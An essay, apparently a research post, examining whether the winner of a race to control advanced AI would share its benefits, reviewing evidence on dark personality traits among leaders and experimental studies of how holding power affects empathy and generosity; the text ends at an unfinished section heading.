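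People who want to build advanced AI still need researchers, investors and officials, all of whom can walk away from someone they distrust. At least early in the race, this favours people who are trustworthy or can seem so for long enough. The protection weakens as AI improves and developers need these people less, so it may be weakest at the end of the race, when a ruthless contender would have the most to gain by betraying everyone.

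### Ruthless winners who might still share

Even a contest that strongly favours ruthlessness may select only weakly against generosity. Suppose willingness to break rules correlates 0.3 with winning and 0.5 with low generosity, and is the only link between them. Winning and low generosity then correlate at only 0.15 (0.3 × 0.5). The top 1 in 1,000 contestants would be half a standard deviation less generous than average, and 3.3 percent of them would come from the least generous 1 percent. The figure of 0.5 is a guess, but unless rule-breaking and low generosity are nearly the same trait, the contest will select for low generosity less strongly than for rule-breaking.

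Willingness to help others when it takes little sacrifice may be even less closely connected to winning. A person who betrays a business partner for a billion dollars evidently values the money more than the partner, but might still give up a ten-thousandth of their fortune to make everyone on Earth comfortable. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* makes a related point about meat. Most people care about animals to some degree, but not enough to stop eating them, and the essay is fairly hopeful that technology will make it much easier to act on that compassion. It is less hopeful about people who have considered their own malevolence and approve of it, some of whom regard empathy as a weakness. These people won't become kind just because kindness takes less sacrifice.

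Good conduct might also fade once power is secure. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replies that conquerors have often been nice for practical reasons too. The commenter argues that Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed its help, and that he might have killed nearly everyone if he had been able to replace anyone on Earth with something he liked better. A contest that rewards the appearance of kindness could thus select people whose generosity ends when they win.

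The traits most likely to connect winning with not sharing may be a strong positional preference and enormous ambition, rather than dark traits. A contest for control of advanced AI offers the chance to stand above everyone else forever, which appeals most to people with a strong positional preference. The preference gives them a reason to enter, a reason to continue when others would settle for being rich, and, if it outweighs their goodwill, a reason to keep everyone else poor. The contest also appeals to people whose plans are large enough to use the resources of every galaxy. Either kind of person could want power badly and share little of it without being cruel or even dishonest.

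## Dark personality traits among leaders

A contest for power selects for callous people to the extent that callousness correlates with winning. Psychologists have measured this correlation for psychopathy, narcissism and ordinary disagreeableness, mostly among managers and students, and found it to be small, from about zero to 0.2. These results come from contests much milder than a race to control advanced AI, and they depend on how researchers identify narcissists and psychopaths.

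### Questionnaires, interviews and guesses from afar

Much of this research relies on self-reports. In the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, the most widely used test of narcissism, people choose which of two statements suits them better, such as "I like to be the center of attention" or "I prefer to blend in with the crowd". Somebody hoping to run a company has more reason to lie about this than a student filling in a form for research, who has little. People with strong dark traits also tend to conceal them, and may deceive themselves. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) found that leaders' narcissism correlated 0.29 with their own ratings of their effectiveness, but only 0.02 with their peers' ratings.

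Ratings by colleagues avoid the vanity in self-ratings, but colleagues see only part of a person's conduct and may be swayed by a boss's charm. The person under study may also choose the raters. When Anderson and colleagues followed up American graduates years after college, the graduates supplied the email addresses of the co-workers who rated them.

Many researchers measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist, which was developed largely on offenders. An assessor interviews the person, reads their file, and scores 20 items, such as lack of remorse and pathological lying, from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 40. This relies less on the person's honesty, but it requires a detailed file. Prisons keep one on every inmate, while companies seldom give researchers access to comparable records.

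Chief executives rarely take personality tests, so some researchers have looked for signs of narcissism in public records, such as the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report or the ratio of their pay to that of the next-highest-paid executive. Grijalva and colleagues suspected that researchers who devise their own measures might unintentionally bias them towards the result they expect, but found no sign of this in the six samples in their data that used such measures.

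Of 40 studies of politicians' dark traits, 80 percent relied wholly or partly on ratings by experts or members of the public. Most of these raters have never met the politician they are rating, and they may not agree with one another. When seven Belgian political experts rated Donald Trump's personality, they agreed little on most of the broad traits.

### Psychopaths in the boardroom

After a talk to Canadian police in 2002, Robert Hare, who devised the Psychopathy Checklist, told a questioner, "Not all psychopaths are in prison. Some are in the Boardroom." The questioner was a journalist, and the remark became international news within days, though very little research supported it at the time.

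*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) reports psychopathy checklist scores for 203 managers and professionals whose employers had picked them for management training. Babiak, who scored them, was a consultant to the seven employers, which were American companies or the American branches of global ones. Twenty-one of the 203 were chief executives, presidents or heads of divisions. Nearly 4 percent of the whole group reached the threshold for psychopathy, compared with 0.2 percent of the general population, according to Green Left's *Corporate managers have more psychopathic traits, says study* (2011). Many popular claims about psychopathic bosses go back to this comparison.

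Four percent of 203 is about eight people. At the general public's rate, it would be fewer than one. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true rate among such managers anywhere from 2 to 8 percent. The larger problem is that Babiak, who was already interested in problem employees, did all the scoring himself. He discussed some of the scores with Hare, but nobody scored the managers a second time. The companies also weren't a random sample, since they had hired him and agreed to open their files.

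The comparison with the public is also indirect. The community studies had used a shorter version of the checklist, so the team converted the managers' scores to equivalent scores on that version. In other data, the rate of psychopathy in the general population is 2 percent or more. At 2 percent, the managers' rate would be about twice the public's, rather than the twenty times in the popular comparison. The managers' average score was lower than the public's, so any excess came from a few extreme scorers.

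In the study, managers with more psychopathic traits got higher ratings from their companies for charisma and presentation, which included creativity, strategic thinking and communication, but lower ratings for teamwork, management skills and accomplishments. This suggests that if companies promote people who present themselves well, a few psychopaths might rise despite doing the job badly.

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) is a meta-analysis that pools 92 samples from earlier studies. Psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader and a weak negative correlation with being an effective one. Men accounted for the correlation with becoming a leader, which was almost zero among women. Women with stronger psychopathic tendencies also tended to be less effective leaders. Landay and colleagues concluded that worry about psychopathic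 bosses "may be overblown", and Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was nothing to suggest that "every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths".

The results also depend on how leadership is measured. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* notes that the pooled data linked psychopathy to the number of leadership positions people had held, but not to whether their peers saw them as informal leaders. Psychopathic people may be better at getting leadership positions than at getting followers. They may also change jobs more often, which would increase the number of positions they have held.

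Writing about the same results for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms say that the average chief executive is probably not a psychopath, but that organisations are failing to screen out dangerous men. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that both psychopathy and Machiavellianism went with worse performance at work. Ordinary careers apparently don't keep such people from the top, although a contest that rewarded only good work would tend to.

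### Why narcissists get picked

The evidence that narcissists rise to leadership is somewhat stronger. Grijalva and colleagues pooled 18 samples with 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and coming to be seen as a leader. (The raw figure was 0.12, which they adjusted upwards to account for imprecise measurement of both.) Twelve of the samples consisted of undergraduates, typically strangers who discussed a problem in a group and then rated one another as leaders, with no real power at stake. In the six samples of working adults, the correlation was 0.12.

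Narcissists owe some of their early charm to dressing well, moving confidently and being funny. In a study by Paulhus that Grijalva and colleagues describe, students who met for discussions over several weeks found the narcissists in their group confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but hostile, arrogant and cold by the last. The pooled data fit this pattern, with a correlation of 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them for longer, although the difference could be due to chance.

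Grijalva and colleagues trace the whole advantage to extraversion, the tendency to be outgoing and assertive. Narcissism correlates 0.55 with extraversion, and extraversion correlates 0.33 with becoming a leader. From these figures we can work out how much narcissism adds when two people are equally extraverted:

(0.16 − 0.55 × 0.33) / (1 − 0.55²) ≈ −0.03

So narcissism itself adds nothing, and an employer who hires an outgoing person who isn't a narcissist gives up nothing. But if groups choose outgoing people, and outgoing people are more often narcissists, the winners will still be more narcissistic than average, even though nobody was looking for narcissism. At a correlation of 0.16, the top 1 in 1,000 would be about half a standard deviation more narcissistic than other people.

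Narcissism seems to be more closely tied to how leaders behave than to who becomes a leader. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025), a newer meta-analysis from Virginia Tech, pooled 24 samples with 5,498 people and found a correlation of 0.44 between leaders' narcissism and destructive leadership, which broadly means treating subordinates or the organisation badly. Part of that correlation may come from people who dislike their boss and so call him both a narcissist and a bully. Even so, it is far larger than any correlation between narcissism and getting the job.

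### Fourteen years after college

Anderson and colleagues followed American students who had taken personality tests before starting their careers, so they could separate selection from the effects of power. Their main finding was that disagreeable people had no advantage in gaining power.

The first study followed 457 people, who reported their influence over decisions, their control over subordinates and their rank. People who were one standard deviation more disagreeable had only 0.045 of a standard deviation more power, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For extraversion, the difference was 0.25. The second study followed 214 people and also asked 540 of their co-workers. It found differences of 0.02 for disagreeableness and 0.24 for extraversion. Extraversion predicted power in both studies, so the method could evidently detect an advantage of that size.

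Anderson and colleagues also found that a moderate level of disagreeableness wasn't best. Disagreeableness didn't help men more than women, or people in large organisations more than those in small ones.

The second study looked at how people behaved at work. Those with more power intimidated others somewhat more (a correlation of 0.21), but they were also more helpful and considerate (0.36), better at their jobs (0.45) and better at "political behaviour", such as building alliances with influential people (0.49). Disagreeable people were no better than others at political behaviour. Each extra standard deviation of disagreeableness added 0.11 standard deviations of power through intimidation, but took away 0.16 through unhelpfulness.

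This is good evidence against nasty people having a large advantage in ordinary careers, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The margin of error in each study runs up to about 0.15, so the true figure could be as large as the correlation for narcissism, and the weak link that Landay and colleagues found for psychopathy is well within that margin. Disagreeableness is also much milder and broader than psychopathy. It covers people who are merely blunt or quarrelsome, who may make enemies that a smooth manipulator would avoid.

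Being disagreeable did not keep people from gaining power. Anderson and colleagues point out that organisations gave power to disagreeable people at the same rate as to agreeable ones, although hierarchies supposedly exist to put in charge the people who serve the group best.

### The very top, and contests with weak rules

The graduates had all attended selective universities and were about 38 when Anderson and colleagues asked about their power. The first study left out anyone in an organisation with fewer than five people, which would exclude a founder whose company was just starting. It therefore provides little evidence about whoever comes first out of thousands, or about people who build their own organisations instead of rising within someone else's.

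Some of the graduates worked in places they described as harsh, mean, suspicious and selfish. If weak rules favour nasty people, nasty people should have done better there. In the first study they may have had a slight advantage in more combative workplaces, but the estimate was small enough to be chance, and it was smaller still in the second study. Even these workplaces have labour law, a personnel department and colleagues who can resign, so they don't show how nasty people would do without such constraints.

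Without these protections, intimidation might still add 0.11 while unhelpfulness took away only half as much as before, perhaps because people could no longer refuse to work with a bully. Disagreeable people would then have a net advantage of about 0.03. If unhelpfulness took away nothing, the advantage would be the full 0.11, enough to make the top 1 in 1,000 more than a third of a standard deviation more disagreeable than average. Intimidation might also work better where nobody punishes it. These figures only extrapolate from office life, but they show how much the original result depends on people being free to withhold their help.

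Elections are a little closer to a race for control of advanced AI, and the findings about them are less reassuring. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) cites one study in which less agreeable politicians tended to be more successful, and another in which candidates who scored high on psychopathy won more votes, as did conscientious candidates.

Nai and Toros compared 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies, including Putin, Erdoğan, Duterte and Trump, with 143 other candidates in elections around the world between 2016 and 2019. More than 1,800 scholars of politics rated the candidates, with about six experts for each. The leaders with autocratic tendencies scored higher on all three dark-triad traits and lower on agreeableness and emotional stability. They scored higher on the dark traits even when compared only with other right-wing politicians. Nai and Toros call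 the differences consistent and often substantial, according to a summary by the University of Amsterdam (2020).

The result is probably broadly right, but it is partly circular. Nai and Toros chose the 14 because observers commonly describe them as autocrats, based on conduct such as bullying opponents and attacking the press. The experts had to judge personality largely from the same conduct. They also leaned slightly to the left, answered only two questions per trait, and gave their ratings after each election, when they knew who had won.

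The comparison is also between leaders who concentrate power and leaders who don't. The autocrats seem to have darker personalities, which fits the idea that dark traits and willingness to break rules go together. But the comparison doesn't show whether dark traits helped the autocrats win, because that would require comparing them with the people they beat. All 14 autocrats ran in elections, so they are not a sample of people who took power by force.

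### How common dark traits are

Even a contest decided at random would sometimes produce a malevolent winner, because dark traits aren't especially rare. Psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect roughly 2 percent of people or more, although both diagnoses set an arbitrary cutoff on a continuous range. Around 3 percent of people who took the dark-trait tests on DarkFactor.org gave combinations of answers that would be worrying in someone with significant influence over advanced AI.

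Single questions can produce higher figures. In a study of more than 37,000 people, over 16 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering with them. Many were perhaps thinking of someone who had wronged them, and few would act on the wish, but a controller could act on it with little risk of suffering in return.

People who seek out a website about dark traits aren't a random sample, and neither are the contenders in an AI race. If we guess that roughly 3 percent of people have worrying levels of these traits, a short list of five picked at random would include at least one such person about 14 percent of the time.

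### What personality says about giving

The evidence so far concerns who rises, but the cheap-sharing argument depends on what those people do with the money. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) pooled 770 studies that related 51 personality traits to behaviour in six economic games, including the dictator game. Across the games, the correlations between a trait and prosocial behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. Even the most informative trait therefore explained only about 7 percent of the differences in prosocial behaviour between people (0.26² ≈ 0.07).

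Suppose people in a dictator game give $3 out of $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $2. We would expect someone two standard deviations towards the selfish end of a trait that correlates 0.26 with giving to give about $2, or $1 less than average. If narcissism were linked to giving just as strongly, and were the only reason winners gave less, then winners who were the top 1 in 1,000 would give about 28 cents less than other people. Selection of this strength could hardly, by itself, stop winners from sharing when sharing requires little sacrifice.

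These are averages over ordinary people, though, and a few people who would never give anything barely affect a correlation. In most of the six games, players have some selfish reason to be generous, because the other player can reject an offer, repay trust or retaliate. The dictator game is the only one in which the other player is powerless. Thielmann and colleagues argue that a trait affects behaviour only in situations that let people act on it. A greedy person and a generous one may behave alike when cheating brings immediate punishment, but differently when they can keep the money without consequences.

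By the same reasoning, greed should matter less when giving requires little sacrifice, while spite and a wish for superiority should matter as much as before, as in the earlier algebra. If this is right, the traits that best predict stinginess over $10 in a laboratory are not the ones to worry about in a controller. However, this is an inference from the theory, and no laboratory can offer stakes high enough to test it properly.

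Psychologists use the term "communal narcissists" for people who think they are exceptionally caring and want others to admire them for it. They are perhaps the narcissists most likely to give for the sake of admiration. Their critics, and people who refused their gifts, might fare worse.

People behave fairly consistently in these games, with a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 when the same people repeat a game and about 0.4 between different games. Past behaviour is therefore a better guide to how someone will act than any of the personality scales, at least while the situation stays the same. The situation would change greatly for someone who no longer needed anybody's good opinion.

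### Diagnosing AI executives from a distance

Commentators sometimes apply these labels to the people who run AI companies. Under its Goldwater rule, the American Psychiatric Association asks members not to give a professional opinion on public figures they haven't examined. One objection, noted in the European Student Think Tank's *The Human Factor* (2025), is that the rule might stop professionals from warning the public, but such warnings are useful only if they are usually right.

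Suppose 2 percent of executives are psychopaths, and an expert relying on interviews, leaked emails and former colleagues' stories correctly identifies 80 percent of them while wrongly suspecting 10 percent of the rest. That would be impressive accuracy given the evidence. Out of 1,000 executives, the expert would correctly suspect 16 and wrongly suspect 98, so a suspected executive would have a 14 percent chance of being a psychopath. If 10 percent of executives were psychopaths, that chance would rise to 47 percent.

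Good works don't rule out dark traits either, because these traits can coexist with sincere moral convictions. Stalin, who probably had many of them, repeatedly risked prison for communism before it brought him any power, and Hitler described the slaughter of animals to his colleagues at dinner to put them off meat. Even if an executive's concern for humanity is genuine, we can infer little from it about how they would treat people who stood in their way.

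Personality predicts giving only loosely, so even an accurate diagnosis of a leader would leave us mostly uncertain about whether they would share. An executive's past conduct, such as deceiving a board or keeping an expensive promise that nobody could have enforced, is better evidence than a psychiatrist's diagnosis based on watching them on television.

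## What holding power does to empathy and restraint

If winning changes an executive's character substantially, we can't judge from their record how they would share. Power might make people colder, in which case someone with an admirable record, or someone picked by lottery, could still end up keeping everything. It might instead make people kinder, so that a ruthless winner turns out better than expected.

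Psychologists can study the effect of holding power separately from selection by assigning power at random. When a coin toss decides who is in charge, the people who get power are on average no more ambitious or callous than the people who don't, so any consistent difference that appears later must come from the power.

### Approach and inhibition

Many of the experiments test versions of the theory in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003). The theory builds on an older idea that two systems govern behaviour. The approach system drives people towards food, money, sex and other rewards. The inhibition system makes them hold back and look for danger. Powerful people have many rewards within reach and few people who can punish them, so power activates the approach system. People without power depend on others who can hurt them, so they are more inhibited.

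Keltner and colleagues derive twelve predictions from this. They expect power to bring good moods, attention to rewards, quick automatic judgements and uninhibited behaviour, and powerlessness to bring bad moods, careful thought, and attention to threats and to what other people want. Two of the predictions bear directly on sharing. Powerful people should be more inclined to see others as means to their own ends, and more likely to behave in socially inappropriate ways.

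Power could have these effects without reducing anyone's goodwill. A junior employee may be considerate to colleagues because she needs them, and stop once she is promoted. Power would seem to have corrupted her, although she had given little weight to others' interests all along. Likewise, someone who had suppressed a generous impulse for fear of annoying the boss might act more kindly after replacing him.

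The theory also predicts that accountability and threats to a person's position change how power affects their behaviour. Someone who answers to nobody would presumably show the uninhibited behaviour most strongly, but researchers could not put a volunteer in that position.

### How experimenters create power

To make participants feel powerful or powerless, experimenters most often ask them to write an essay. The high-power group writes about a time when they controlled or influenced someone else, and the low-power group writes about a time when someone controlled them. Other experimenters assign roles, such as boss and subordinate, and let the boss decide something that affects the subordinate. A few only show participants words related to power or powerlessness. Guo and Yun (2026), in *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, gave some students a 12 × 12 grid of Chinese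 characters hiding 18 words, 13 of them words like "authority" and "command". Other students searched for words like "helpless".

Psychologists have treated these methods as roughly interchangeable since *From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) found similar results with two of them. People who held power in a group task were more likely to take another card in blackjack, and those who had only been reminded of power were more likely to do something about an annoying electric fan.

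Writing an essay about a time they had power changes only how powerful people feel, which is quite different from having power. Even in real organisations, people's rank and their sense of power correlate only moderately, at 0.31 in one study and 0.42 in another, according to *Ranking Low, Feeling High*. A senior manager who has announced her retirement may feel powerless, while a security guard may not.

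Many experiments also compare people who feel powerful only with people who feel powerless, without a neutral group. If the powerful group is less kind, power may have made them so, or powerlessness may have made the other group more attentive. Only the first explanation would be a reason to expect power to make a controller less kind.

### Foreheads, rubber balls and leaders' pay

In a 2006 experiment, Galinsky, Magee, Inesi and Gruenfeld had 57 students recall either having power or lacking it, and then draw a capital E on their own foreheads. The students could draw the letter so that it read correctly to someone facing them, or so that it read correctly from their own point of view and was backwards to everyone else. In the high-power group, 33 percent drew it from their own point of view, compared with 12 percent of the low-power group. Galinsky and his co-authors interpreted this as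 evidence that power makes people less likely to adopt someone else's perspective, but the sample was so small that the difference comes from only a handful of students.

*Power changes how the brain responds to others*, a 2014 paper by Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi, tests whether power affects motor resonance, which is the brain's tendency to activate some of the same networks when we watch a movement as when we make it ourselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, participants wrote about having power over someone, someone having power over them, or the previous day. They then watched a video of a person squeezing a rubber ball while the team used magnetic pulses to measure how strongly their motor cortex responded. The high-power group showed less resonance than the low-power group.

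Mirroring someone's hand movements is very different from caring about their welfare. Inzlicht himself thinks everyone has the capacity for empathy but that using it depends on motivation, according to *Being richer makes us worse people, study says* (2014), an article in the student newspaper The Varsity. If he is right, power would leave people able to empathise but less motivated to do so.

Guo and Yun had 146 Chinese students write about a time when they had power or a time when they lacked it, and asked them to rate their own sensitivity to other people's feelings. Those who recalled having power averaged 4.14 out of 7, and those who recalled lacking it averaged 5.33. This difference of 1.45 standard deviations is very large, but it may not accurately measure the effect of power. The two groups differed by only 0.55 standard deviations in how powerful they felt, and if feeling powerful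 were what lowered their empathy, we would expect the difference in empathy to be the smaller of the two. Writing about a time when someone controlled you may stir up feelings that have little to do with power, and the study had no neutral group for comparison.

Games played for money more closely resemble the choice a controller would face. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues let leaders decide alone how much to pay themselves and their followers. A leader could choose a payout that helped the whole group, or one that increased the leader's own earnings but left the group with less in total. The experimenters varied leaders' power by changing the number of followers and the range of choices. In the first study, with 478 people, leaders made more corrupt choices when they had more followers, and also when they had a wider range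 of choices. A wider range gives a leader more opportunities to be selfish, so the second effect needn't mean that leaders' feelings had changed.

In a second study, with 240 people, Bendahan and colleagues followed leaders' decisions over time. Corruption was highest among leaders who had a lot of power and had started the game with high testosterone. Honest people made fewer antisocial decisions at the start, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. This implies that choosing an honest winner would help less than we might hope.

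Mead (2018) suspected that narcissism was the link between testosterone, power and corruption. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment in which 206 people gave saliva samples and completed what they thought were leadership tests. The researchers told everyone that they had the best score, so all received the same flattery. Half then became the "boss" of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, while the others shared control equally. Among people with high testosterone, becoming the boss raised the entitled and exploitative side of narcissism, which psychologists associate with mistreating others.

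If this result holds up, holding power caused some of the narcissism that researchers find among leaders, and the correlations between narcissism and leadership overstate how much selection favors narcissists. But the result appears mainly in one part of a sample of 206, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### What happened when others tried again

In 2016, Many Labs 3, a large collaboration to check published findings, repeated ten psychology experiments at 20 universities and online. One came from the same 2006 paper as the forehead task. In the original experiment, people who had written an essay recalling a time they had power were worse at noticing that a reader without their background knowledge would miss the sarcasm in a message. When the experiment was repeated with thousands of participants instead of a few dozen, the difference was close to zero. The project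 didn't repeat the forehead task, but that task relied on the same kind of essay.

Another well-known way of making people feel powerful also replicated poorly. An early experiment found that holding an expansive posture raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people more willing to take risks. When Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test in 2015 with 200 people, the posture made participants feel more powerful but had no detectable effect on their hormones or risk-taking.

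Reviews of the subject don't always mention such failures. Tobore (2023), in *On power and its corrupting effects*, still presents the posture result as established, and lists many studies linking power to greed, hypocrisy, overconfidence and cruelty. The number of studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because a review that sets out to describe corruption will naturally collect studies that found some. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, are more cautious. They write that power usually makes people feel entitled, but that its consequences aren't always bad.

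The Varsity article mentions a recommendation to repeat the motor resonance experiment with more people. Farwaha and Obhi (2019) later applied the same technique to social media in *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram*, but comparing people by their Instagram following doesn't test whether writing an essay about power reduces motor resonance.

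### An average close to zero

Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 106 effects from 48 papers with 14,871 participants. "State power" here means a temporary feeling of power, not government power. They found no significant overall difference between high-power and low-power groups in helping, donating, cooperating and similar behaviour.

The method of creating power made no clear difference either. The estimate was −0.03 standard deviations for essays and similar exercises, −0.10 for assigned roles and −0.22 for words, all of which could be due to chance. Unpublished studies had about the same results as published ones, so selective publication doesn't seem to have hidden a large effect in either direction.

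The effect of power averaged near zero, but individual results ran from −2.20 to +1.89, a far wider range than chance would produce. Two Chinese experiments that assigned people to roles and observed how altruistically they behaved found effects of −2.00 and +0.95. The effect evidently depends a great deal on the situation, and the most striking possible factor is whether anyone is watching.

Power made people behave more prosocially when others could see them (g = 0.75), so the average person in the high-power group was more prosocial than about 77 percent of the low-power group. When nobody could see, power appeared to make people less prosocial (g = −0.37), though the margin of error, −0.76 to 0.02, just includes zero. Power also increased prosocial behaviour when a request appealed to self-interest (g = 0.72) but not when it appealed to altruism (g = −0.07). These results suggest that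 powerful people give when they benefit from it, for example through a better reputation.

The evidence behind this pattern is thin. Only 10 effects involved visible behaviour, and they came from four papers, all with participants whom Zhu and colleagues class as Eastern. Two of the papers report experiments with the same numbers of participants and the same proportions of women, so they may describe the same people. In another of the four, by Yao Qi and colleagues, the public requests also appealed to self-interest while the private ones didn't, so it is hard to tell whether visibility or self-interest mattered.

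The study table in the paper also appears to contain errors. In 21 of the 106 rows, the effect is negative but lies outside its own margin of error. For example, one experiment has an effect of −0.86 and a margin from 0.40 to 1.32, whose midpoint is +0.86, so either the minus sign or the margin is wrong. Five of these rows are among the 13 effects for behaviour that nobody could see. A simple average of the 13 effects as printed is about −0.41, but if those five minus signs are mistakes, it becomes about +0.14. The minus signs may well be correct, and the pooled estimates may not depend on the printed margins. Until someone checks the original papers, the claim that power makes people stingier in private is weaker than it first appears.

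### An audience of eight billion

If the finding about visibility is right, it could strengthen the cheap-sharing argument, because paying an income to everyone on Earth is about the most visible form of generosity possible. A controller who wanted admiration would have no better way to win it, and in the earlier algebra a desire for admiration has the same effect as goodwill.

However, the same controller could get most of the credit while giving much less. People can see whether they receive money, but they might not know how much there was to share. If they believed the economy had grown tenfold when it had grown a thousandfold, a small gift would seem generous. A controller with influence over the news could maintain this belief.

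An audience also matters only to someone who cares about its opinion. The participants in these experiments were students who, even when given power, would go on living among people whose respect they wanted. A controller might care what posterity or a few friends think and be indifferent to everyone else's opinion.

### Power as a release for existing motives

A rival to the corruption theory holds that power frees people to act on motives they already have. *Ranking Low, Feeling High* calls power a catalyst in this sense and traces the idea to work by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh in 2001 and by DeCelles and colleagues in 2012.

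Chen and her co-authors distinguished people who mostly respond to others' needs from people who mostly keep track of what they are owed. In one experiment, they gave students power by seating them in a professor's chair instead of the visitor's chair. Power made people who responded to others' needs more considerate and people who kept track of what they were owed more selfish. DeCelles and colleagues found something similar for moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. Power was associated with more self-interested behaviour among people with a weak moral identity, but not among those with a strong one.

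The experiments by Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee also fit this view. In the last one, people reminded of power were more likely to act in a social dilemma, where private and group interests conflict. They did so whether acting meant giving to the group or taking from it.

Power over actual subordinates may even create a sense of responsibility. In an experiment by Tost and Johnson, which Zhu and colleagues include in their meta-analysis, people assigned to a powerful role behaved more prosocially than people assigned to a weak one (g = 0.40). People who only recalled having power hardly differed from people who recalled lacking it (g = 0.06), perhaps because they had no subordinate to look after. But across the whole meta-analysis, the effect for assigned roles was slightly negative, so this can't be the usual result.

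Some of the good that powerful people do may come from not needing approval. In *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) separated power from status, which is respect from other people. In experiments with 824 people, they measured willingness to help or prevent harm when doing so could damage the helper's reputation, so that vanity couldn't explain it. People in powerful roles were more willing than those in high-status roles, and in one experiment they were also more willing than people with little power or little status.

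In another study by Hadar and colleagues, 150 people divided money anonymously in a dictator game. Those who felt more powerful gave more, while those who felt more respected gave less. We would expect people who felt powerful to give less if power made people selfish whenever nobody was looking. But the researchers measured the feeling of power instead of assigning it, so some other trait may have made people both feel powerful and give more.

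Powerful people seem to help others less when they lack status, meaning other people's respect. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* reports this pattern in both a survey of 78 American workers and an experiment with 142 people. Status made no such difference among powerless people. The way a controller wins may therefore matter. The head of a widely admired company would start with both power and status, whereas somebody who took over by deceiving a board or a government might have power but be widely despised.

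*Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (2025) reports an experiment with 199 people in which those who held power felt more grateful than those who lacked it, and this gratitude made them more willing to return favours. A controller who felt that way might reward the engineers, investors and allies who had helped, but most of humanity would have done the controller no favour to return.

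Selection matters more if the catalyst theory is right than if power corrupts everyone to the same degree. If power frees people to follow their own inclinations, then small differences between contenders, now hidden by the need for allies and the fear of punishment, would show in full after one of them won. We would then learn much more from how a contender behaved when unconstrained than from how they behaved under a watchful board. Bendahan's honest leaders are a problem for this theory, because if honesty was among their existing motives, power should have helped them act on it. Perhaps they also wanted the money, and power released that motive instead.

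### Politicians who barely won

Real officeholders hold power for years, and with more at stake than a student in a professor's chair. We usually can't learn what office does to politicians by comparing them with other citizens, because the two groups differed before the politicians were elected. To avoid this problem, Enemark, Gibson, McCubbins and Seim (PNAS, 2016) recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost an earlier election. When a few votes decide a race, the winner and loser are likely to be similar people, so which of them takes office is close to random.

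The politicians played games that measure reciprocity, the tendency to repay kindness with kindness. Those who had held office reciprocated more than those who had narrowly missed it, so holding office had apparently changed their behavior in a way most people would call an improvement.

Reciprocity is less reassuring in someone who controls advanced AI than in a local councillor. Enemark and his co-authors point out that it underlies most political exchange, including help for constituents, vote trading between legislators, and corruption. A politician learns to return favours because he will soon need more of them. Someone who controlled machines that could do everything might lose the habit, or keep it only towards the few people who could still be useful. Returning favours is also different from being generous to people who have given nothing.

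The study counts against the idea that power always makes people more selfish, because these politicians had more power than any student in a laboratory, and had it for much longer. But they held a limited office under laws they hadn't written, and voters could remove them.

### From an hour in charge to control of AI

Participants in laboratory experiments hold power for about an hour, over small sums, and the experimenter decides when it ends. They know that researchers will read their answers, and ethics committees would not let them seriously hurt anyone. If power corrupts gradually, or only when people feel safe from punishment, the experiments would miss most of the effect. They would also miss any tendency for rulers to mellow once they no longer feared rivals.

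The participants are also mostly people who never sought power. Random assignment is useful because it keeps selection out of the results. But whoever wins an AI race will probably have wanted to win it for years, and we might learn little about such a person from an experiment on students who wanted course credit or a little money. The results on testosterone suggest that power affects some people much more than others, so even a reliable average could be a poor guide to how it would affect one controller.

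Sharing would take far less sacrifice from a controller than from a player in these games, so a modest rise in greed might change behaviour in the laboratory without affecting sharing that takes little sacrifice. We can roughly estimate the effect using the $10,000 trillion economy again. Suppose, as before, that each standard deviation towards callousness divides the weight on others by ten, and that a fall of one standard deviation in prosocial behaviour is equivalent. A controller who started with a weight of 0.01 would have given each person about $12,400 a year. If power shifted them by 0.37 standard deviations, the estimate for unseen behaviour, they would give about $5,300. At 0.76, the bad end of the margin of error, they would give about $2,200. If the contest had already selected a winner one standard deviation more callous than average, that winner would have started at about $1,200,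 and a shift of 0.37 would reduce this to about $530. Growth could make up for any of these losses.

The sum assumes that power shrinks the weight on others but never brings it to zero. Growth couldn't make up for a larger change, such as from goodwill to contempt, or from wanting to be rich to wanting everyone else to submit. Mead's bosses became more entitled within a single session, but they were still far from either change. Such a change might take years of flattery and obedience, longer than any experiment has run.

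## Whether power without rivals makes a ruler kinder

Seth Herd expects years of absolute power to make most people kinder, as long as nobody can threaten them. He defended this view in a 2026 LessWrong debate with cousin_it, who expects a ruler with that much power to treat everyone else badly. They exchanged about ten rounds of private drafts over a month, each strengthening his statement against the other's. They still disagreed when they stopped revising and published.

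### Herd's case for secure power

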